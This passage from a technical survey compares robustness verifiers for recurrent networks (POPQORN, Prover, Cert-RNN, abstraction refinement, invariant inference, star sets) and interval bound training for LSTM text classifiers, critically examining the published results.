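Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on one LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units, perturbing one frame at a time. They tested only ten images because POPQORN was slow. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN across the frames. For the first frame, whose perturbation passes through every time step, Prover (LP) took 65 seconds per image, Prover (OPT) took 348 and POPQORN took 2,160.

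The planes may not account for the whole improvement in radius, because Prover also bounds the difference between two class scores directly and POPQORN does not. Running POPQORN's planes with Prover's final comparison would separate the two effects, but the published experiment doesn't include that combination.

### Cert-RNN against POPQORN

Du and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained eight vanilla networks and nine LSTMs on MNIST. They also trained one vanilla network and one LSTM, each with 32 units, for each of three text tasks: judging film reviews, detecting toxic comments and detecting malicious web addresses. They drew 1,000 correctly classified test examples for each network and repeated each experiment five times.

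The adversary could change one frame at a time, with the change measured in the maximum norm. For each frame, the search started at a radius of 0.5 and took 12 steps of shrinking size, which located the certified radius to within about 0.0001. Each example's result was the smallest radius among its frames. The frames must be image slices, as in the other two studies, although Du and colleagues describe the digits as sequences of pen strokes. They give each frame of a two-frame input 392 values, which is half the pixels of an image.

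The headline result is that Cert-RNN certifies a radius of 0.0157, 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's 0.0084. At a radius of 0.01, Cert-RNN certifies about 75 per cent of the examples and POPQORN 25 per cent. These figures come from a vanilla network with two time steps and 32 units, which has no gate products, so they don't test Cert-RNN's planes. Cert-RNN's average radius was between 1.3 and 1.9 times as large as POPQORN's on the eight vanilla MNIST networks, and 2.3 times as large on the vanilla network for film reviews.

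On the nine LSTMs, the ratio ranged only from 1.02 to 1.29. The results for the LSTMs with 32 units were:

| Time steps | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | Cert-RNN-Pre radius | POPQORN time (minutes) | Cert-RNN time | Cert-RNN-Pre time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 0.0132 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 0.0132 | 150 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 0.0071 | 552 | 29 | 7.6 |
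| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.0031 | 1,523 | 91 | 21 |

Cert-RNN's radius is 1.23 times as large as POPQORN's at one time step and 1.04 times as large at seven. The one-step network is an unusually easy case because it receives the whole image as a single frame and starts with a cell state of zero. Its forget product is therefore zero, which leaves only two gate products to bound for each hidden unit.

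At seven steps, the averages differ by 0.0002, while the radii have a standard deviation of about 0.0016 across examples. Du and colleagues report significance tests for the vanilla networks but not for the LSTMs. They also compare volumes, raising 1.86 to the power of 392 because a frame has 392 values. With so many dimensions, this comparison makes even tiny gains in radius look enormous. In the seven-step network, where a frame has 112 values, a radius 1.04 times as large gives about 80 times the volume.

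The time saving persists as sequences grow. Cert-RNN was 11 to 21 times faster than POPQORN on the nine LSTMs. On the one-step network with 32 units, the published times give a ratio of 17.6, although Du and colleagues report 23 elsewhere. The times must cover whole batches of examples, because at 1,523 minutes per example, 1,000 examples would take nearly three years.

On the vanilla MNIST networks, POPQORN ran 4 to 9 times as fast as Cert-RNN. Du and colleagues attribute this to POPQORN having a parallel implementation, while Cert-RNN did not. If so, Cert-RNN's formulas may save more computation than the LSTM times indicate.

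The order of speed reversed again on the vanilla text networks. For film reviews, POPQORN took 1,342 minutes and Cert-RNN took 40. Vanilla networks need no planes, so the time it takes to find them cannot explain POPQORN's slowness. POPQORN may have been slow because its implementation could not process sentences of different lengths in parallel.

POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify a single word in the text LSTMs, so Du and colleagues did not run it on them in full. Cert-RNN did complete its runs, certifying average radii of 0.0080 for film reviews in 41 hours, 0.0117 for toxic comments in 65 hours and 0.0097 for web addresses in 164 hours.

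### The value of joint planes

Cert-RNN-Pre bounds each gate product one operation at a time and is otherwise identical to the full Cert-RNN. Du and colleagues ran both versions on the same LSTMs, so any difference in the results comes from the rules for gate products.

The joint rules gave larger radii on all nine LSTMs. With 32 units, the radii were 1.42 times as large at one time step, about 1.33 times at two and four, and 1.81 times at seven. The full version took about three times as long as the coarse one at one step and more than four times as long at seven.

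These gains look large compared with those in the earlier worked examples, where joint planes reduced the slack by at most about a quarter, and hardly at all for narrow input ranges.

A small change to each pixel can still produce a wide range inside the network. If the weights from 784 pixels to a hidden unit had an average size of 0.05, a radius of 0.0187 could move the unit's pre-activation by up to 0.73 in either direction, which is wide enough for curvature to matter. The wider output of a coarse rule also becomes the input range for later operations, so the errors compound. This probably explains part of the larger gain at seven steps, though each row of the results comes from a different trained network.

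POPQORN also fits its planes to the whole gate product, and it certified larger radii than Cert-RNN-Pre on all nine LSTMs. At seven steps, the certified radius was 0.0054 for POPQORN, 0.0056 for Cert-RNN and 0.0031 for Cert-RNN-Pre. Enclosing each gate product as one function therefore seems to have mattered more for these LSTMs than the choice between zonotopes and backward substitution.

### Two disputed claims about POPQORN

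Du and colleagues say that their radii are larger because zonotopes preserve correlations, while POPQORN loses them by using interval arithmetic. This description doesn't fit POPQORN's tilted planes, and Du and colleagues themselves describe POPQORN as propagating linear bounds when they discuss their experiments.

Their own measurements also count against the explanation. Cert-RNN-Pre uses zonotopes and tracks the same correlations as the full version, yet it does worse than POPQORN on every LSTM. The larger radii on vanilla networks remain unexplained. Cert-RNN and POPQORN bound tanh with different lines, and Cert-RNN carries zonotopes forwards while POPQORN substitutes backwards, but the experiments do not vary these choices separately. The final comparison of class scores cannot be the cause, because both methods bound each score separately and compare the bounds.

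Du and colleagues could have run POPQORN as well as Cert-RNN in their all-frame test. They left it out on the grounds that it cannot handle an adversary who changes every frame, but Ko and colleagues tested it against exactly this adversary on MNIST. Ko and colleagues also show how the radius for each frame limits the distortion of the whole input. With $m$ frames and radius $\varepsilon$, the total distortion in the $\ell_p$ norm is at most $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$. For their LSTM with 4 frames and 32 units, the Euclidean radius of 0.2321 per frame allows a total of 0.4642.

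The all-frame test covered the eight vanilla MNIST networks. For the network with two steps and 32 units, perturbing both frames instead of one reduced Cert-RNN's average radius from 0.0157 to 0.0126. For the network with 14 steps and 32 units, perturbing all 14 frames instead of one reduced it from 0.0270 to 0.0127.

Two of the eight results appear to be wrong. For the network with four steps and 32 units, the published average, standard deviation and running time are all 0.0044. For seven steps and 32 units, the average all-frame radius is also 0.0044, which is larger than the single-frame radius of 0.0037. It should be smaller, because an adversary that can change every frame is stronger. The test included no LSTMs, so it provides no evidence about gate products when every frame varies.

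### Why a smaller radius does not mean a less robust network

The seven-step LSTM had a certified radius of 0.0031, 0.0054 or 0.0056, depending on the verifier, although its true robustness was the same each time. A certified radius depends on both the distance to the nearest adversarial example and how much precision the verifier loses in computing its bounds.

Showing that one network is less robust than another requires an attack on the first that succeeds at a distance where the second is certified. The published averages are far from meeting this condition. For LSTMs with 32 units, Ko and colleagues certified average distances of 0.0202 with 4 frames and 0.0099 with 14, but their attack needed average distances of 0.2546 and 0.3148, so either network could be the more robust one.

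Du and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LSTMs with fewer time steps or fewer hidden units are more robust. They suggest that extra units give an adversary more to attack and make the network generalise less well. For film reviews, Cert-RNN's average radius was 0.0207 on the vanilla network and 0.0080 on the LSTM. They suspect that this gap arises instead because the error from bounding gate products grows at each time step. The same error could also explain why their certified radii shrink as LSTMs run for more time steps.

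Cert-RNN states that vanilla networks have larger certified radii than LSTMs on the same dataset. This holds for the three text tasks but mostly fails on MNIST. The vanilla networks and LSTMs tested on MNIST share five combinations of time steps and hidden units, and the LSTM has the larger Cert-RNN radius in four of them.

The results on hidden units conflict too. For vanilla networks with 4 frames, Ko and colleagues found that increasing the number of units from 32 to 128 raised the certified radius from 0.0190 to 0.0243 and the attack distance from 0.2561 to 0.3537. The rise in both is better evidence about robustness than a rise in the certified radius alone, because the verifier's looseness does not affect the attack distance. It is not proof, since the attack may work less well on wider networks.

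Differences between trained networks can outweigh differences between verifiers. Ko and colleagues obtained a radius of 0.0165 for their LSTM with seven steps and 32 units while letting every frame vary. Du and colleagues ran POPQORN on an LSTM of the same size and obtained only 0.0054, even though they let just one frame vary, which should have given a larger radius. The two groups trained their networks separately, and training or some other difference in set-up changed the result by a factor of three, far more than the 4 per cent between POPQORN and Cert-RNN on Du and colleagues' network. Radii from different papers therefore cannot be used to rank the verifiers. Du and colleagues did not include Prover in their tests.

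### Sensitive strokes and words

A verifier that perturbs one frame at a time computes a separate radius for each frame. Ko and colleagues treat the frames with the smallest radii as the most sensitive. They first tried this on an LSTM that takes digits as input in the form of pen movements, where each frame records the displacement from the previous point.

For a handwritten "1", the starting point had a fairly large radius, which they interpret as a weak link between the starting position and the digit written. Points late in the sequence generally had larger radii than early ones. In a "4", the radii were small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second, where the points strongly affect the shape.

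They then applied the method to an LSTM that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in one question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. Du and colleagues ran a similar analysis on toxic comments and chose five examples to present. In all five, the word with the smallest radius was one that a person might also pick out: "stupid", "idiot" twice, "hypocrisy", and "loser" tied with "mental".

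However, a word's position also affects its radius. Ryou and colleagues found smaller certified radii for early frames with POPQORN and both versions of Prover. They say this is because errors from the first frame pass through all later time steps, while errors from the last frame affect only the end of the calculation. Ko and colleagues instead attribute the larger radii of late pen movements to the network's behaviour, since a late point has less influence on the overall shape. The radii alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

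The toxic comments show the same pattern. In the first example, the radius is 0.0183 for the opening word, "this", and 0.0564 for the last word, "page". The fourth word, "stupid", has the smallest radius at 0.0178, only slightly below "this". "Junk" comes much later and has a radius of 0.0334, the same as "is" shortly before it. Ranked by radius alone, "junk" would seem less important than every word in the opening phrase. In another comment, a comma has the second-smallest radius.

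A word's position cannot explain every difference in radius. "Hypocrisy" is the tenth item in its comment and has a radius of 0.0085, while the words on either side have 0.0129 and 0.0120. This sharp local drop more likely reflects the network's response to the word. But Du and colleagues had no labels for word importance, so they judged the rankings by inspection, and five selected examples cannot show how often the rankings are right.

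A large radius proves that no smaller change to that word's vector can alter the prediction if the other words stay fixed. The method cannot prove that a word matters, however, because a small radius may just result from loose bounds in the verifier.

That distance may also be too short to reach any other word. For words without a pretrained vector, Du and colleagues drew each coordinate at random between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Two such words differ by about 0.067 per coordinate on average, nearly six times the average LSTM radius for toxic comments. The radii describe small shifts in a word's vector, which may not be a useful guide to what happens when the word is replaced.

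Attacking each word separately would give upper bounds to compare with the certified radii. If an attack on "stupid" succeeded at a distance certified as safe for "page", the network would be provably more sensitive to "stupid" than to "page" in that comment.

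## How the bounds loosen over long sequences

POPQORN, Prover and Cert-RNN all proved less robustness on MNIST LSTMs that had more time steps. The networks with more steps may be easier to fool, but a verifier also loses precision at every step and passes the looser bounds on to every later step.

### How one error enlarges the next

Take a vanilla network, and suppose that parallel lines enclose the tanh of unit $r$ at step $t$ to within $\eta_r^{(t)}$ of their centre line. The upper and lower linear bounds on a class score then have the same input coefficients, and the distance between them is

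$$2\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{r} \left|\lambda_r^{(t)}\right| \eta_r^{(t)},$$

where $\lambda_r^{(t)}$ is the unit's coefficient in the backward recursion. A longer sequence adds terms to this sum. It can also make the terms larger, because the errors $\eta_r^{(t)}$ depend on ranges that include the errors of earlier steps.

The enclosure at step $t$ contains unreachable hidden states as well as reachable ones, and the pre-activation ranges at step $t+1$ have to cover both. The lines that bound the activation function fit less closely over these wider ranges, so the next enclosure contains even more unreachable states.

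A model with a single number per step shows how this builds up. Let $r_t$ be half the width of a typical state's range after $t$ steps, starting from $r_0 = 0$, and suppose that

$$r_t = \kappa\, r_{t-1} + c\, r_{t-1}^2 + \varepsilon.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is the share of the existing width that the linear part of the cell passes on, and $\varepsilon$ is what the new frame adds. The middle term is the relaxation error, which is quadratic because the multiplication error of a gate product is $\delta_a\delta_k$, and both half-widths grow roughly in proportion to $r$. For a vanilla network with ranges centred on zero, the term would be cubic.

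With $\kappa = c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the model gives these half-widths:

| Time steps | No relaxation error | Errors computed on error-free ranges | Full recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 14 | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.339 |

Relaxation adds almost nothing to the half-width at 4 steps, but it adds 0.199 at 14. It would add only 0.082 if the verifier could compute each error on a range that earlier errors had not widened, so more than half of the 0.199 comes from earlier errors making later ones larger. By step 18 the half-width has passed 2.5. In a real LSTM, the limits on the sigmoid and tanh would eventually stop this growth.

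In a network that forgets, where $\kappa$ is below 1, the half-width settles at a fixed value as long as $\varepsilon \leq (1-\kappa)^2/4c$. For $\kappa = 0.8$ and $c = 1$ this limit is 0.01, and at that $\varepsilon$ the half-width approaches 0.10, compared with 0.05 without relaxation error. At $\varepsilon = 0.011$ the half-width has no fixed value to settle at and grows with every step. A slightly larger perturbation can therefore make a proof that works at any length fail on long sequences.

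The model treats all units alike and counts the whole quadratic term as error, although part of that term comes from real curvature in the gate product. It shows how the bounds loosen but can't predict a certified radius.

### The gap between certificate and attack

The MNIST experiments of Ko and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters in trained networks. The table shows their average results for LSTMs with 32 units under the maximum norm, with the two ratios added:

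| Time steps | Certified radius | CLEVER-RNN estimate | Attack distance | Attack ÷ certified | Estimate ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16.0 | 5.6 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 31.8 | 12.3 |

The maximum norm makes the comparison across lengths fairly clean. The adversary may change each of the image's 784 pixels by up to $\varepsilon$ however many frames the image is cut into, so the set of altered images is the same for all three networks. As the number of steps increases from 4 to 14, the certified radius halves, while the attack distance rises by about a quarter.

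Part of the gap may come from the attack, which isn't guaranteed to end up near the closest adversarial example. It puts most weight on finding any misclassification and reduces the perturbation only after it has found one. Its score is the largest perturbation among the frames.

If the CLEVER-RNN estimates were accurate, the attack distances would be about 3.3 times too large at 4 steps and 2.6 times too large at 14. The attack would then be weak at every length but no weaker on long sequences, and the gap would grow because of the verifier. But the estimates carry no guarantee. The table also compares three separately trained networks, so some of the change may come from training.

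Gate products cannot be the only cause of the loosening, because it also occurs in vanilla networks, which have no gates and need only bounding lines. For vanilla networks with 32 units, the attack distance is 13.5 times the certified radius at 4 steps, 18.5 times at 7 and 34.8 times at 14. These ratios are slightly higher than those for the LSTMs. Better planes for gate products would therefore leave much of the looseness in place.

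### Splitting ranges that cross zero

One remedy is to split a difficult range in two and prove the property for each part. Branch-and-bound verifiers for feed-forward networks already do this. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) applies the idea to recurrent networks, starting from POPQORN's bounds.

If those bounds fail to certify an input, the verifier picks a hidden unit whose pre-activation range includes both negative and positive values. It considers two cases, one where the pre-activation is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. For each case, it recomputes the ranges at all later time steps and then the class scores. The input is robust if both cases succeed. If either fails, the verifier can split another unit.

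The benefit of splitting at zero depends on the activation function. For a ReLU unit with a pre-activation between $-0.04$ and $0.09$, the two parallel lines that enclose the function are $0.04 \times 0.09 / 0.13 = 0.028$ apart. After the split, the function is a straight line on each side of zero, so this error disappears. A tanh is still curved on each side, so the error only shrinks. For a range of $\pm 1$, the split halves the distance between lines with the chord's slope, from 0.164 to 0.082 on each side.

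For smooth functions, Lin and Hong therefore also describe a rule that looks for the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. The rule can also leave the function unsplit. They use it for LSTMs. As with the volume between two planes, the smallest area need not give the tightest final bound.

An early split can help more than a late one because it narrows the ranges at every step that follows. In an illustrative example with two time steps, the initial lower bound on the correct class's score is 0.18 and the upper bound on a wrong class's score is 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one unit at the first step changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, which proves robustness without a split at the second step.

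The verifier cannot split every candidate, because each split can double the number of cases. It ranks the candidates with SHAP, a family of methods that uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a network's output among its parts. Here, SHAP uses gradients to estimate how much each hidden unit at each time step contributes to the correct class's score. The verifier keeps the five units with the largest contributions and splits them in time order. The experiments allow at most 31 splits, enough for a full binary tree of five levels.

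A unit can contribute a lot to the score and still have a small relaxation error. The product $|\lambda_r^{(t)}|\,\eta_r^{(t)}$ from the formula above would measure the unit's direct share of the looseness, but not its effect on later ranges. Lin and Hong compare their method only with unrefined bounds, so their results don't show whether the SHAP ranking beats a simpler rule. They leave rules that predict the gain from a split to future work.

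### What splitting recovered

The experiments used the first 50 test examples of each dataset and let the adversary perturb every frame within a Euclidean ball. The radius rose from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. When the unrefined bounds first failed on an example, the refined verifier tried to certify it at the same radius. The table shows how often it succeeded on vanilla networks, combining the results for 16, 32 and 64 units:

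| Task | Time steps | ReLU networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 8 | 64% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 12 | 42% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 24 | 31% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 32 | 31% | 20% |
| MNIST pen strokes | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| MNIST pen strokes | 35 | 25% | 24% |
| MNIST pen strokes | 40 | 25% | 17% |
| MNIST pen strokes | 45 | 13% | 21% |

These percentages may overstate the gain. A success means that refinement certified the first radius at which the unrefined bounds failed, which is only 0.001 above the last radius they certified. The gain could be greater, but counting successes doesn't measure it.

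Refinement succeeds less often on longer sequences, where a fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the accumulated error. It also struggles with wider networks. On pen strokes, it recovered only 4 of 200 examples across the four tanh networks with 128 units.

The method covers gated cells, but only in a small test on MNIST, using LSTMs with 4 to 32 units and 1 to 7 time steps. Across all widths, refinement recovered 55 per cent of the failed examples at one step, 64 per cent at two, 45 per cent at four and 21 per cent at seven. Lin and Hong attribute the decline after two steps to the additional gate relaxations at every step. They leave GRUs to future work.

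Refinement took longer than the unrefined method at every sequence length in the run-time comparison. It took longer for tanh than for ReLU because the verifier must fit new lines for every case. SHAP scoring took longer on longer sequences but runs only once per example, and most of the extra time went into checking the cases. The gains are therefore smallest on the sequences that take longest to verify.

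### Training with every frame perturbed

A developer can also train the network so that the verifier's bounds stay tight. *RNN-Guard* does this for an adversary who perturbs all frames at once. During training, Zhang and colleagues compute a set that encloses all possible outputs, find the worst classification loss in that set and combine it with the ordinary loss. The network learns weights for which the set contains few wrong answers. Interval training for text classifiers uses the same principle with simpler bounds.

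*RNN-Guard* encloses values in an InterZono, which pairs a zonotope with a box that records the range of each function's output. The verifier takes the narrower of the two ranges for each neuron before it relaxes the next function. The box is meant to stop chord-slope lines from extending the range beyond the true limits of a sigmoid or tanh.

On an LSTM with 32 units for Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, adding the box raised certified accuracy from 6.80 to 14.81 per cent, with almost no change in running time. On a GRU of the same size, certified accuracy rose only from 17.38 to 17.83 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of nonlinear functions in an LSTM.

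For the same task and LSTM size, replacing ordinary training with *RNN-Guard* training raised certified accuracy from 0.41 to 65.29 per cent when every word's vector could be perturbed by up to 0.03 in the maximum norm. Accuracy on unperturbed reviews fell only from 75.24 to 73.94 per cent. It fell further for the vanilla network with 32 units, from 75.00 to 67.58 per cent.

Training is slow, however. One pass through the film reviews took 3,487 seconds for the LSTM with 32 units, compared with 9.4 seconds for ordinary training. On the larger Yelp dataset, one pass took almost 13 hours.

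After ordinary training, a standard gradient attack failed on 44.70 per cent of the reviews, and a stronger attack that searches over many attack methods failed on 30.32 per cent. The true robustness could lie anywhere between the verified 0.41 per cent and 30.32 per cent, so the low verified figure does not mean that nearly every review had an adversarial example. Training may have made the network more robust, made its bounds tighter, or both.

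A more serious problem is that the certified figures contradict the attack results. For the LSTM trained with *RNN-Guard*, the stronger attack failed on only 56.80 per cent of the reviews, yet Zhang and colleagues report that 65.29 per cent are certified. No attack within the certified limit can succeed on a correctly certified example, so the attack should have failed on at least 65.29 per cent. The same contradiction appears in all eight *RNN-Guard* networks for which they publish both numbers. For a vanilla toxic-comment classifier with 64 units, the figures are 42.96 per cent under attack and 78.48 per cent certified.

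The two experiments may have used different examples or perturbation limits, although the paper describes the settings as consistent. If they didn't, some of the certificates must be wrong. One possible cause is the published formula for the tanh box, which uses the bounds on the input instead of the tanh of those bounds. For an input between 1 and 2, it gives a box from 1 to 2, while the true output lies between 0.76 and 0.96. This may be only a misprint, but code that followed the formula would be unsound and could overstate the benefit of adding the box.

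Even if the certificates are correct, the experiments do not show how the benefit changes with text length, because Zhang and colleagues report only one certified accuracy for each network and dataset, calculated over short and long texts together.

### Proofs that do not unroll the network

The error in the bounds can't accumulate over time steps if the verifier never unrolls the network. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids unrolling by finding invariants, conditions that hold at every time step, and using them to reduce the verification of a recurrent network to non-recurrent problems.

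A small example shows how such a proof can work. Let $h_t = \tanh(0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$ and every $x_t$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Induction shows that $h_t$ always stays between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. The bound holds for $h_0$. If it holds for $h_{t-1}$, then $0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$ also lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. Since tanh never moves a number away from zero, the bound holds for $h_t$ too, and therefore at every step of a sequence of any length.

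The earlier limit on an LSTM's cell state, $P/(1-F)$, is an invariant of the same kind. If the old cell state is within this limit, the new one is at most $F \cdot P/(1-F) + P = P/(1-F)$. The proof requires gate bounds that hold at every step, but not a separate enclosure for each step.

The hard part is finding an invariant that is true and strong enough to prove the property. In the one-number model, a fixed limit exists for $\kappa = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but none exists for $\kappa = 1$ with any positive $\varepsilon$. A network that keeps adding to its memory therefore needs a limit that grows with time. A single limit for all steps can also be much too wide for the early ones.

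Jacoby and colleagues report that their proof-of-concept implementation performs orders of magnitude better than the previous state of the art. The induction argument applies to any recurrent cell, gated or not, but a verifier still has to check the step from one state to the next, which for an LSTM includes the gate products.

### Star sets

Another approach keeps the unrolled computation but uses more precise sets. A star set consists of a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and a condition $P$ on their coefficients:

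$$\left\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i \;:\; P(a_1, \dots, a_k) \text{ holds} \,\right\}.$$

If $P$ only requires every coefficient to lie between $-1$ and $1$, the set is a zonotope. A star set can also include linear constraints that connect several coefficients, so it can describe shapes that a zonotope can't.

These constraints allow exact calculations for ReLU. When a unit's range crosses zero, the verifier splits the star in two, constraining the unit's input to be negative in one part and positive in the other. It sets the unit to zero in the negative part and leaves it unchanged in the positive part. This adds no relaxation error, but the number of sets can double at each such unit. With 32 units that all cross zero, a single time step could produce more than four billion sets. An over-approximate version avoids this by keeping one larger star.

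In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) extended both the exact and over-approximate versions to recurrent networks. They report that their exact method is 10 times faster than earlier methods and their over-approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times faster. These speedups don't measure how quickly the over-approximate sets loosen as the sequence gets longer.

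Exact star sets do not extend to LSTMs because a star with linear constraints has flat sides, while the sigmoid, the tanh and the gate products generally produce curved sets that the verifier has to relax. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies star sets to LSTMs using NNV, the verification tool that Tran and colleagues designed their method for. Work on vanilla and gated networks has thus moved towards sets that keep more constraints. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which add on-off variables to a zonotope so that one set can represent several separate pieces.

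## Training LSTM text classifiers with interval bounds

Refinement and star sets use more computation to verify a given network. In 2019, two groups working on text classification instead kept the verifier as simple as possible, using plain intervals, and penalised loose bounds during training so that intervals could prove properties of the finished network.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, a network computes the score $ax - b\tanh(x) + 0.5$, and a positive score is correct. With $a = b = 1$, this is the earlier single-input example plus $0.5$. The true minimum score is $0.262$, but the interval lower bound is $0.5 - 1.762 = -1.262$, so the proof fails. With $a = 0.238$ and $b = 0$, the true minimum is again $0.262$, and the interval lower bound equals it.

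For any weights, the interval lower bound is $0.5 - |a| - 0.762|b|$. Training that raises this bound shrinks both weights, even where their effects would cancel. It therefore favours networks like the second one, but also rules out useful computations that depend on cancellation.

### Building the word lists

Jia and colleagues took their word substitution sets from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a word vector space where antonyms are far apart. A language model then rejects replacements that lower the log-probability of the surrounding text by more than 5, which is a factor of about 150 in probability if the logarithm is natural.

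The original attack changed one word at a time and recomputed the lists after each change, so a word could drift from the original over several replacements. Jia and colleagues compute all the lists from the original text and let each word change only once. The choices at different positions are then independent, which allows a separate box at each position. With up to eight neighbours plus the original word, each position has at most nine options. About 33 positions with full lists would give the median of $10^{31}$ texts mentioned earlier, all covered by one successful certificate.

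A network that gave every word the same vector as its neighbours would be robust to swaps between them without any interval bounds. But Jia and colleagues found that, because neighbours link into long chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would then share one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The network has to distinguish these words while still tolerating each swap between neighbours.

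The box around a list of word vectors can include many vectors that are not in the list. Suppose two interchangeable words have the vectors $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and a layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives $0$ for both words. If the verifier draws the box first and passes it through the layer, the result ranges from $-1$ to $1$, because the box also contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If it applies the layer to each word and then draws the box, the box contains only $0$.

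Jia and colleagues therefore add a trainable layer that transforms each pretrained word vector before the verifier draws the box. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development set, compared with 72.5 per cent in the standard set-up. After interval training, the layer had shrunk the box relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary for 78.2 per cent of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5 per cent after normal training.

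### From the box to the training loss

The LSTM classifier reads the review in both directions, averages the hidden states and computes a single score from the average. Intervals follow the same route, using the corner rule for each gate product, and end in an interval for the score. The usual classification loss falls as the score moves towards the correct side, so its largest value over the interval lies at one end. Call the ordinary loss $f$ and this upper bound $u$. Training minimises

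$$(1-\omega)\,f + \omega\,u,$$

summed over the training examples, where the weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. The bound comes from a forward calculation, so standard gradient methods can reduce it along with the ordinary loss. One pass through the data takes two to four times as long as in normal training.

At the start, intervals on an untrained network would be very wide. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with small boxes. If a coordinate of the original word's vector is $\phi$ and the full box runs from $l$ to $u$ in that coordinate, training uses

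$$\left[\phi - \tau(\phi - l),\;\; \phi + \tau(u - \phi)\right]$$

and raises $\tau$ steadily from 0 to 1. Over the same period it raises $\omega$ from 0 to its final value, which is 0.8 for film reviews. The LSTM spends 20 passes through the data on this stage. Training then continues with the full boxes until certified accuracy on the development set stops improving.

To test the schedule, they started one or both quantities at their final values. Certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews was:

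| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raised gradually | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full boxes from the start | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Full weight from the start | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Both at full value from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors and ignores their order, while the convolutional one applies the same filters to every short window of words. Jia and colleagues conclude that growing the boxes slowly is important. For the LSTM, this holds only if the penalty weight also starts at zero. If the box size and penalty weight both start at full value, the LSTM loses just half a point. Perhaps a network that first trains with almost no penalty learns weights that give very loose bounds, and these weights are then hard to fix with full-size boxes. The experiment reports one result per setting,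 so small differences may be noise.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues compared interval training with normal training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each training text. They attacked each network with a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates promising sets of substitutions. The table gives accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB test reviews:

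| Network | Normal: attacked / certified | Augmented: attacked / certified | Interval-trained: attacked / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each cell. The normally trained LSTM therefore classifies at most 6.9 per cent of the reviews correctly under every substitution, and the interval-trained LSTM at least 63.0 per cent. This gain of at least 56 percentage points shows that interval training makes the model more robust and does not only tighten the bounds.

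Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does worse than the other networks because bounds can grow looser along its long computation paths. The bounds on the finished LSTM are fairly tight, though, since its accuracy under attack is only 1.7 points above its certified accuracy. The LSTM is also provably less robust than the convolutional network, because its accuracy under attack is 64.7 per cent, while the convolutional network's certified accuracy is 74.2 per cent. If loose bounds are the cause, they probably pushed the LSTM during training towards weights that classify less well.

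The certificates are also quick to compute. For the convolutional network, 1,000 of them took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. Interval training also nearly eliminated errors that needed many substitutions, so when the attack succeeded, it usually changed only a couple of words. Most of the remaining errors were on reviews where the network had been unsure before any words were changed. It had put more than 70 per cent confidence in the correct class in only 14 per cent of these errors, compared with 92 per cent for the normally trained network.

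In the second task, which used the SNLI dataset, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The adversary may change only the second sentence. One of the two networks tested, a decomposable attention model, uses attention to compare the words of the two sentences, so Jia and colleagues also derived interval rules for dot products and softmax.

| Network | Normal: attacked / certified | Augmented: attacked / certified | Interval-trained: attacked / certified |
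|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| Decomposable attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

Data augmentation works much better here than on film reviews. Reviews can run to hundreds of words, which allows far more combinations than a few random copies can represent. The interval-trained attention model's certified accuracy is still higher than the augmented model's accuracy under attack, but only by 1.6 points.

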